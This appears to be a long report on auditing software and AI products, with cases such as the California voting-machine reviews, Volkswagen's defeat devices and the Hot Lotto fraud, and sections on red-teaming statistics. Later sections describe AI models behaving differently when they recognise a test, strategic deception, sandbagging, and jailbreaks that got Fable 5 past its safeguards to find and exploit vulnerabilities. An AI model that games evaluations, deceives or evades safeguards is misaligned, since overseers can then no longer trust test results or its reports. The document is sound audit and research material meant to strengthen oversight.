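Knowing whether the company would notice a fault and could reverse its effects is more useful to a decision-maker than a severity score alone. A company might accept a fault that it could catch and undo, but not one that would leave no trace.

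### How certified machines had passed

All three systems had passed federal testing. Burstein, Good and Mulligan (2007), in *Review of the Documentation of the Sequoia Voting System*, found that the laboratories reported little about how they had tested particular requirements and, with one exception, gave no reasons for concluding that Sequoia met them. Hoke and Kettyle (2007), in *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System*, found one laboratory's reports on Diebold's hardware reasonably thorough, but another's evaluation of the software and documents ran to just 16 pages. They also found that Diebold had shown the laboratory much stricter security policies than those in its customers' manuals. A code reviewer could not have noticed this difference, which is a good argument for having a document team.

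Sequoia had passed an outside security assessment for Alameda County in 2006. The consultants called the system inherently secure, partly because attackers could not obtain and study the touchscreen machine's private operating system. Less than a year later, the red team found that the operating system's simple, predictable memory layout made the attack easier.

The manufacturers objected that the California tests were unrealistic. Bishop (2007) explains in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the red teams deliberately made no allowance for procedures that might protect the machines, such as locked storage. The objection is partly fair, since the tests can't show how likely anyone was to steal a real election, and Blaze and colleagues say they did not study county practices. But the red team easily got past the seals that Sequoia's representatives had fitted, and the code review showed that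 the software's defences were weak however carefully a county guarded its machines.

### Confidential findings and the state's decision

The reviewers wanted the public to understand the problems without giving attackers what *Risks of E-voting* (Bishop and Wagner, 2007) calls a "road map". In the published report on Sequoia's code, numbered marks replace file names, function names and line numbers, and a confidential annex explains each mark. The red team also kept the details of its attacks in a confidential report. The code reviewers destroyed all the company's material when they delivered their report on July 20. According to The Brad Blog's *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released*, the researchers had to stay silent until the state published or 45 days had passed, whichever came first. A time limit like this prevents a client from suppressing findings by never releasing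 the report.

Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems on August 3 and reapproved them the same day with conditions, according to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens for early voting, but on election day they could use only one per polling place, for voters with disabilities. Officials had to hand-count every vote cast on them. Hart's electronic machines and all three makers' paper-ballot scanners could stay in wider use with tighter security and more checks after each election. All counties had to reinstall the machines' software, and Bowen banned modems and wireless connections.

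The conditions made it easier to detect and correct a false count but did not repair the software. Blaze and colleagues doubted that acceptable procedures were possible for some parts of the Sequoia system without a comprehensive redesign. Bowen had little time to look for alternatives, because state law required six months' notice before an election and the presidential primary was on February 5.

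That deadline also limited the audit. Hoke and Kettyle's team received nearly 1,000 pages of Diebold's technical documents on July 13, the day its evaluation was supposed to end. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier thought the reviewers were lucky the machines were so bad, since such a short inspection could have missed better-hidden faults. He warned that next time a manufacturer might avoid embarrassment by delivering its worst code late. A fourth company, ES&S, agreed to take part only on June 25, too late for testing, according to an order by the California Secretary of State. Bowen withdrew approval of its Los Angeles system and restored it, with conditions, only after a separate review, and a company that expects to lose its market if it delays has much less reason to do so.

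### AI reviewers

AI models can now do much of the reading that the California teams had no time for. A model that works as an agent reads a section of code, identifies a possible fault, writes an input that should trigger it, runs the program and uses the result to revise its analysis. It can repeat this for thousands of possible faults. In August 2025, seven teams' automated systems competed in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They found 54 of the 70 faults that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 faults that the organisers had not planted. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, although specialists had been reading and fuzzing its code for years. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated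 14 of them high-severity.

People still have to decide which reports are true and what to fix first. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. Auditors can avoid most of this wasted effort by accepting only reports that include an input that reproduces the fault.

When a scan finds nothing, auditors need to know how good the scan was. They can measure this by planting faults and counting how many the model catches. If it finds 18 of 20 planted faults and 45 real ones, its success rate is 90%, so there are probably about 50 real faults, five of them still unfound. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted faults resemble the real ones, and hidden back doors are likely to be harder to find than faults the auditors invent quickly.

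### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof covers every case within its stated limits, while tests and reviews only sample a program's behaviour. The pharmacy's auditors might want a proof that any order the program sends, whatever the request, matches the drug, strength and quantity in the prescription record. A small, well-studied checking program verifies each step, so the auditors don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

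Such proofs used to take far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to repair faults in the code. Much commercial software is built on open-source libraries, so one proof could save many auditors from examining the same component.

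The auditors have to read exactly what each proof states. One published result shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V, an open chip design, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they do one thing at a time. The result does not cover larger inputs or a product that uses the library for several tasks at once, and it does not show that the library returns correct answers.

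The refill proof needs the same care. If the statement leaves out quantity, the program could send 300 tablets instead of 30 and the proof would still be valid. The proof also assumes that the prescription record is correct, so it wouldn't catch a doctor's typing error. And it assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly, unless somebody has verified those too. Proofs are most useful for small, critical pieces of ordinary code with a rule that people can state precisely, and nobody has a comparably precise rule for good advice to a frightened patient.

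### Clean code and trained models

An audit of hiring software shows that finding no faults in the code can prove little about a product that learns its behaviour from data. The company pymetrics had job candidates play short games and trained models to predict from their play who would do well in a job. It paid researchers at Northeastern University to check how it built those models. The contract let the auditors publish even unfavourable conclusions, but gave pymetrics a chance to protect trade secrets and fix faults first.

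In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues examined pymetrics' claim that it tested each model for bias before using it, and retrained it if necessary. The test was the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. If 30% of men pass the screening, at least 24% of women (four fifths of 30%) should pass. The auditors read the source code and ran the process on data. They concluded that pymetrics applied the rule as claimed, and that its models did not use candidates' sex or ethnicity to score them.

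The main criticism was that the scope was too narrow. The audit checked whether pymetrics did what it claimed, but not whether the games predicted success at work or were fair to people with disabilities. A program that chose candidates at random would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule too. The rule can also miss discrimination when a company applies it to sex and ethnicity separately. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the program passes 50 white men, 30 white women, 30 black men and 50 black women. Men and women pass at the same rate, and so do black and white candidates, but white women and black men pass three fifths as often as white men and black women.

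Critics also questioned the auditors' independence because four people from pymetrics co-wrote the academic account of the audit, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), with the four auditors. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examines early audits of hiring software and the incentives behind them. The pymetrics audit was still better evidence than the company's own assurance, because the auditors had seen the code and could publish what they found. It supports the claim about the bias test, but it does not show that the software is fair in general.

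Reading the code could not have answered the wider questions anyway. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains that a hiring model may learn its rules from data on current employees and their performance. Even if every line is correct, the same training program will produce a different model for a different set of employees. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned this from ten years of applications, mostly from men.

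## Testing the product's behaviour

Auditors have to test a model trained on data by using the product, because the code doesn't show how the model will treat people. They try to make it misbehave and count how often they succeed. One harmful answer is easy to understand and hard for the company to dispute, but a clean result is harder to judge because its value depends on who did the testing, how long they had and what they tried.

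### Turning the scope into scenarios

A scenario gives the tester a person to play, something that person wants, and a written condition for failure. In one scenario for the pharmacy scope's line on dangerous combinations of medicines, a retired man asks the assistant what he can take for his back pain. He misspells the brand name he has in mind, and he mentioned his blood thinner only once, six messages earlier. The assistant fails if it neither warns him nor passes him to a pharmacist. For the line on privacy, a tester could play the former husband, who knows his ex-wife's address and date of birth and wants to see her prescriptions.

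At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, argued that red teaming works better the more closely it mimics real use. Trial logs and complaint files are good sources of details about how people use the product.

Some scenarios should be harmless, because otherwise the pharmacy's assistant could pass the suicide test by sending everyone who asks about paracetamol to an emergency line. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

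| Type of test | What the testers do | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Ask what customers ask, mistakes included | A misspelt medicine and a forgotten allergy |
| Vulnerable users | Play someone whom a bad answer could badly hurt | A customer who hints at suicide without using the word |
| Deliberate misuse | Ask for something harmful and persist after a refusal | A request for a controlled drug two weeks early |
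| Hidden instructions | Put commands in material that the product reads | A line of text in an uploaded doctor's letter |
| Crossing accounts | Try to reach another person's data | The former husband |
| Dangerous abilities | Measure what the model can do without its safeguards | Whether it would name a lethal dose if a filter failed |

### Recruiting and instructing the testers

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. Behavioural tests also need people who understand the harm being tested for. The pharmacy's auditors would want pharmacists, a suicide-prevention worker, a fraud investigator, some patients, and hackers who are good at getting round safeguards. The hackers can draw out answers that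 a pharmacist would never see, but they need the pharmacist to notice the subtly dangerous ones.

For some releases, OpenAI has asked subject experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, and to score how much the answers would help a novice. It calls this expert probing and reserves the term "red teaming" for attacks on particular safeguards.

What testers find depends partly on their written instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions and set-up varied in thirteen ways, including time limits, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then rewrote five real instruction sheets into 45 versions, gave each to the same AI attacker, and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded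 more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they were moderately specific. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined the harm.

Human testers may react differently from an AI attacker. Still, auditors can easily give different testers different instructions, and should publish those instructions, as Feffer and colleagues recommend. If the result about definitions also holds for people, the full definition of a failure may be more useful to graders than to attackers.

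Before they start, auditors also set an effort budget that states how many people will work on each item in the scope, for how long, and when they may stop. The budget should include grading. If each of 1,000 test conversations takes five minutes to run, the testers need about 83 hours. If two pharmacists then each spend three minutes grading every conversation, that adds 100 hours.

### What to attack

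*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's own operations, favours realistic attacks on the whole system over safety benchmarks that test only the model. Customers use the whole product, so auditors should measure harm there. They can then repeat the tests with the filters off to measure how much harm the filters prevent. If an assistant never names a lethal dose in 300 test conversations, but does so in 40 of them when they are repeated without its filter, the product passes and the company knows not to relax that filter casually. For a similar reason, OpenAI has had outside testers in biology and computer security try its models with and without safeguards.

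Results from one setting may not carry over to another. In June 2026, Anthropic issued a system card (a developer's published account of a model and its tests) that therefore has separate sections on attacks against the model as it writes code, operates a computer and browses the web.

Auditors also choose between fixed tests and open-ended search. Fixed tests allow fair comparisons between models or versions because each gets the same prompts. Oathout and colleagues, writing for the data company Scale AI, ran 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse this way. The leading model with freely downloadable weights gave a prohibited answer to 44% of them, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%. A company that chooses its model on price alone could therefore start with much weaker safeguards. Fixed tests also show whether old faults have come back. OpenAI tested GPT-6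 Astra with jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that testers had found in earlier rounds, then ran new automated attacks.

In an open-ended search, testers follow whatever looks promising, so they can find faults that nobody wrote a test for. But they spend most of their time where the product is weakest. If 50 of their 250 attempts succeed, that does not mean a fifth of customers will come to harm. Auditors should keep these attempts out of any estimate of the failure rate.

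### Human and automated attackers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten security professionals attacked a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, but no one found more than 13. Most of them found the same two vulnerabilities, while usually only one or two people found each of the others. A company that hires a single tester, even an excellent one, should therefore expect that person to miss many vulnerabilities.

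The researchers' own AI system, ARTEMIS, came second overall with nine valid findings. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. ARTEMIS made more false reports than the human testers did and had trouble with programs that had graphical interfaces. It ran on models from 2025, so a current system would probably do better.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to break 30 AI systems on a practice site. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. On some puzzles that needed creativity, users who solved them by hand were about five times as fast as those who used automation. The comparison is rough because the researchers inferred who was using automation, partly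 from the speed and rhythm of the attempts, and think they probably counted some manual sessions as automated. Users who can write attack programs may also be more skilled to begin with.

Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human ideas with automated execution, as does *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). The advice is sensible, but the results from the practice site don't prove it. Users who mixed the two methods there succeeded less often (63.1%) than those who only automated (76.9%), though they may have mixed methods mainly on the harder challenges.

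*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated system that ran 674 attacks and 7,727 trials on one of Meta's models in about three hours. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each trial would need about 386 hours to read them all, or nearly ten working weeks. Automated attackers therefore need automated grading, with people checking a sample and every serious case.

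### Recording and grading

Testers should save the product version, its settings, the full conversation and the time for every attempt, including failed ones. Lin and colleagues gave each participant a standard virtual computer that recorded their methods, and banned destructive actions. One person watched the AI agents as they worked and could stop them at any time. The university's IT staff also monitored the network. Such precautions matter even when experts run the tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests in 2026 and tightened containment after failures in its security controls contributed to an incident.

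Graders need a written rule that the parties agreed on before testing began. Oathout and colleagues score the user's request separately from the model's response, which distinguishes a vague reply to an obviously malicious request from a detailed recipe given in answer to an innocent question. They also want experts to judge whether the output is actually dangerous.

The second person to grade a conversation should not see the first person's verdict. Suppose two pharmacists each mark 12 of the 1,000 conversations about medicines as failures, and only six are on both lists. They agree on 98.8% of the conversations, but the assistant could have failed anywhere from six to 18 times, and the scope allows ten failures. The result depends on the 12 disputed conversations, so a third pharmacist should grade them without knowing the earlier verdicts. AI graders need a similar check. For some long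 scientific tasks, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used two grading models and validated selected answers in a laboratory.

The report should also separate demonstrated harm from suspicion. Lin and colleagues gave full credit for a fault only if the tester had exploited it. Testers who confirmed that the conditions for an attack existed but did not carry it out lost points. For the pharmacy, an unauthorised refill that testers can repeat is a demonstrated failure. If the assistant once greeted a tester by another customer's name and nobody could reproduce it, the auditors should report it as a suspicion and include the transcript.

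A demonstrated failure may matter little if it gives an attacker nothing new. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the models without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Three days after the release, the US government restricted both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

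Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion because it had suspended both products, but the comparison is a good method, and an outsider with the Amazon report could repeat it. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale covers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily someone could learn the technique. A trick that makes the pharmacy's assistant recite the dose printed on the packet would score very low on this scale.

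### What a clean result rules out

The scope's 3,000 clean test orders are one case of a general rule. After *n* independent tests with no failures, auditors can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, meaning that a product with a higher rate would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The rule works because the chance of a clean run at a failure rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Doctors use the same "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's classic 1983 discussion of the problem.

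For the 3,000 tests in the scope, the limit of one failure in 1,000 would still allow up to 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations. The third column below comes from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), and the other columns follow from the same formula.

| True failure rate | Failures in 10 million conversations | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | Chance that 3,000 tests all come out clean |
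|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 299 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,995 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 29,956 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 299,572 | 97% |

The scope's test for suicidal customers allows no failures, but it has only 300 conversations, so an assistant could pass with a true failure rate of about 1%. If 5,000 customers a year mention suicide, up to 50 could get a bad answer. The chain should test more of these conversations, even though they are the hardest to grade. The test on combinations of medicines allows ten failures in 1,000, and an assistant that only just passes could have a true failure rate of about 1.7%.

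These limits assume that the tests are independent. Suppose the auditors wrote 120 basic orders and made 25 variations of each. If the assistant handles one variation correctly, it will probably handle the others of the same order correctly too, so the later ones add less information. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are. With *m* at 25 and *ρ* at 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 orders therefore give as much information as roughly 880 independent ones, and the limit rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 300.

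AI models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so auditors need to state whether they are counting prompts or answers. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. Readers can work out the failure rate per prompt, but not the rate per answer, which is the one a customer would experience.

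The test conversations must also resemble real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets may still resemble actual attacks. But if the pharmacy's auditors write every test in fluent English, their 3/*n* doesn't apply to customers who write in Polish.

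### Attackers who adapt

Random testing can miss failures that an attacker would find and exploit. Suppose one unusual wording gets the assistant to release a controlled drug, and ordinary customers would use that wording once in 10 million conversations. Even 30,000 random tests would almost certainly miss it. A thief who finds it by trial and error will use it every time, and may publish it, so the failure rate for thieves approaches 100% while the rate for ordinary customers stays tiny.

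More prompts do not solve this problem. Kaur counts a hundred requests from one skilled tester as a single trial if each is based on the reply to the last, because the requests are not independent. The pharmacy's four attackers therefore provide at most four trials in their ten days, and fewer if they share notes. If all four fail, the chance that another attacker of similar skill would succeed in ten days could still be as high as 53%, because at that rate all four would still fail about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). Bringing that limit below 10% would take 29 separate attackers, all of whom failed.

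Auditors can learn more from a small team of attackers by measuring how good the team is. They could give it an earlier version of the assistant with known weaknesses, much as code reviewers plant faults to test a scanner. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe products but only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break the pharmacy's assistant cuts the odds that the assistant is unsafe to a ninth, which lowers a 50% probability to 10%. If the team also breaks 85% of acceptable products, perhaps because it counts trivial lapses as successes, the same failure lowers the probability only to 40%. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none publish how often their testers succeed against them.

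Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test before certification can rule out an attacker who stays inactive until the product passes and then strikes.

### How long outside testers get

The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of two leading AI systems, released six months apart, against biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first, but more than seven hours for the second. A team with only one afternoon would have broken the first system but might well have found no universal jailbreak in the second. By December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Protection was also uneven, and often much weaker for requests outside biology.

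Persistence also helped users of the practice site that Mulla and colleagues studied. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. On the university network, the professionals kept submitting new faults throughout their ten hours, so they probably left some faults unfound.

Outside testers of AI models have often had a few weeks at most. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported that its longest period of continuous outside access before a release was more than three weeks. OpenAI reported more than two weeks for its o3 model. xAI had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous abilities for the model covered by the survey. The companies reported these figures themselves and gave only their longest periods, so other testers may have had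 less time. OpenAI also capped the number of queries testers could make, though the cap was higher than the public's.

Longer contracts have since appeared, including the embedded pilots, but access is still irregular. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested models shortly before release. In September 2026, eWeek reported that the UK AI Security Institute had received no early access to Mythos 5.1, although it had tested Mythos 5. An audit report should give both the calendar time and the hours of work, because two weeks of access may include only two days of testing.

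### The charge that red teaming is for show

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed how companies used the term "red-teaming" and found little agreement on what it meant. They thought the method could be valuable, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that most exercises focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models, and that red teaming is a small part of the tools AI safety needs.

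Later evidence strengthens the critics' case. If a company can change the result by rewording the instructions, shortening the test or hiring weaker attackers, it can also arrange a clean result. But outside testers do not always give companies a clean result. *A Science of Scheming* lists Apollo Research's pre-release assessments. In May 2025 Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and in February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

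Kaur best answers the charge by pointing out that auditors can calculate in advance which claims a red-team exercise can support. A few hundred clean tests are strong evidence against a harm that would occur once in 100 conversations. But a clean result from any public test set Kaur examined is almost no evidence against one that would occur once in 100,000, so the company needs another kind of evidence, such as a proof about the code that checks every order.

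This reply applies only to exercises whose organisers publish the numbers of failures and trials. Kaur looked at nine public documents from frontier developers and found just one result that gave both numbers exactly. Readers of the other results can't calculate even the simple limit of 3/*n*.

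## Checking that the results hold for the product sold

A sound audit can still mislead buyers if the product behaves better during the tests than in ordinary use, or if the company sells a different version from the one the auditors tested.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Cars sold in the United States have to meet emission limits in a standard test. The car runs indoors on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The limit for Volkswagen's diesel cars was about 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate and damage the lungs.

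Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When a car is tested on rollers, for example, its wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength during a test and cut them back on the road.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in laboratory tests. A BMW generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, so driving conditions alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

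Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's air regulator tested an updated car and still found too much NOx. The regulator then ran one part of the standard test over and over, and emissions rose as the test went on. When regulators refused to approve the 2016 diesel models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had designed the software to cheat.

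According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the US government's case covered about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016. The 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, or about 2.8 grams per mile, and the 3.0-litre cars emitted up to nine times the permitted amount. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion for civil claims, on top of earlier settlements worth billions.

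Repeating the same test on Volkswagen's cars would only have produced more passes, because their software detected when they were being tested. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such "defeat devices" to its checks. The European Union has required road tests for new types of car since September 2017. Access to the software can also help. In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag and colleagues built a tool to look for test-detecting code in engine software, and it flagged more than 400 of about 900 versions.

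Software can also be built to detect testers and treat them differently. From about 2014, Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify city inspectors who were trying to catch its drivers, and showed them a map with cars that did not exist. The pharmacy chain's auditors should therefore run some tests through ordinary customer accounts, at times and from places the chain doesn't know in advance.

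### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model can behave differently in a test without anyone programming it to. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and test conversations often seem artificial, for example because they offer an implausibly easy chance to do something wrong. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), had models judge whether each of 1,000 conversations came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

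This matters only if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant misses 5% of dangerous combinations in conversations it takes for real, and none in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the auditors' conversations as tests, the auditors will see a failure rate of 0.5%. The scope allows 1%, so the assistant would probably pass the audit and then fail at five times the allowed rate in real use.

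Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model said it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the activation patterns they associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the test. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the 13% is a minimum, and auditors can't solve the problem by discarding the conversations in which the model voices suspicion.

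Training meant to make a model safer can make it harder to test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive its users or developers. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that believing this made it act covertly less often. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. By February 2026, Apollo had declined to assess another model, Claude Opus 4.6, because it mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments.

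A company can also make a model underperform on purpose. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable that a classifier would check whether someone was using the model to develop frontier AI. If so, the product would silently give worse results, according to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*. Anthropic disclosed this, but an auditor who did not know about it could have tested the weakened version and concluded that the model was bad at AI research. Forethought argues that companies should take guaranteeing a model's behavior in use as seriously as specifying how it should behave. Auditors should ask for a list of every rule that changes the product's answers according to the user or the task, and test the product with each rule on and off.

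Hidden abilities are harder to find when nobody discloses them. In the sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute, the most useful countermeasure was further training on correct answers. Auditors can use this method only to test abilities, such as answering chemistry questions. They can't use it to test honesty, because training a model to answer honestly would change the behaviour under test.

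Auditors can make behavioural tests more like real use. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described tests built from real conversations with identifying details removed, in which the model wrote a new reply to the last message. These were much harder for models to recognise as tests than the usual invented scenarios. The pharmacy's auditors could do the same with the logs of a trial run. The method works less well for agents, because a replayed conversation doesn't include the files, accounts and websites that the original agent could use. Auditors with white-box access can also suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, though this may disturb other behaviour. After the release, auditors can compare the failure rate in a sample of real conversations with the rate in the tests, which is the closest equivalent of the road measurements that exposed Volkswagen's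 emissions cheating.

### Matching the program on sale to the code

Auditors can identify a file by its hash, the fingerprint that the enclave in the pharmacy example used to identify the test program. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the auditors publish the hash of the program they tested, anyone with a copy of the product can check whether it is the same program.

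A hash of the compiled program doesn't show that the program came from the source code the reviewers read. The reviewers could compile the code themselves and compare the hashes, but two builds of the same code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. The compiler may insert the date, the name of a folder or a list of files in whatever order the disk returned them. In a reproducible build, the company removes these differences and records the exact version of every tool, so that anyone who follows the instructions gets an identical file. Without a reproducible build, reviewers face the same problem as the Huawei centre, which could not match the code it read to the equipment in use.

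In 2020, intruders altered the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, so that it added a back door during compilation while the source code stayed clean. SolarWinds signed the result with its own key, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The signature showed that the update came from SolarWinds, but not that it matched the source code. If the build had been reproducible, an independent rebuild from that code would have produced a different hash and exposed the change.

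### The Hot Lotto fraud

Hot Lotto was an American lottery run by the Multi-State Lottery Association in Iowa. A computer in a locked room picked the winning numbers, using a radiation detector as a source of randomness. An independent laboratory had certified the system. Eddie Tipton, who worked on the association's computer security, had also written the program that picked the numbers.

In December 2010 a man in a hooded jacket bought the winning ticket for a $16.5 million jackpot at a petrol station in Des Moines. A year later, hours before the deadline, a New York lawyer claimed the prize for a trust in Belize. The lottery refused to pay without knowing who had bought the ticket, and the trust withdrew its claim. In 2014 investigators published a video from the petrol station, and Tipton's colleagues recognised his voice.

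Investigators eventually found the extra code on a similar machine that Wisconsin had kept. On three dates a year, if the draw fell on certain days of the week and after a certain time in the evening, the code bypassed the random source and calculated numbers that Tipton could predict. He could narrow the possibilities from 10.9 million to a few hundred. When investigators ran the machine with its clock set to an old draw, it produced that draw's winning numbers. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 to rigging draws in several states and received a sentence of up to 25 years.

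Investigators said in 2016 that someone had installed the code after a security firm audited the machine. Even a perfect audit would not have prevented that. Testing the numbers for randomness would not have helped much either, because the draws were fair on nearly every day of the year and the rigged numbers also looked random.

An official could have compared the hash of every file on the machine with the certified list before each draw. The check must cover every file, because a hash of the main program alone would miss an added library. It also has to run from a separate, trusted device, since an altered machine could report the old hash. The list should be kept by someone who can't change the machine. Tipton wrote the program and helped to guard it, so the lottery relied on his honesty for both.

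### Identifying a model on the company's server

Auditors can take a hash of the file containing an AI model's weights, but customers usually reach the model over the internet and can't check the hash without the file. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of LMArena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters, according to a statement from LMArena quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena added the publicly released version, which ranked far lower, and tightened its rules.

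Companies can change much more than the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists savings that a provider could make unnoticed, including rounding the weights more coarsely, shortening the text the model can take into account, replacing the hidden instructions and cutting the time the model spends reasoning. Checking a few answers won't reveal a change that affects only some requests.

An auditor can send the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test statistically whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this for 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from Meta's own weights. According to Song, such tests fail when the provider substitutes another model for 20% of requests or fewer. A difference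 does not necessarily mean fraud, since the provider may have used other settings.

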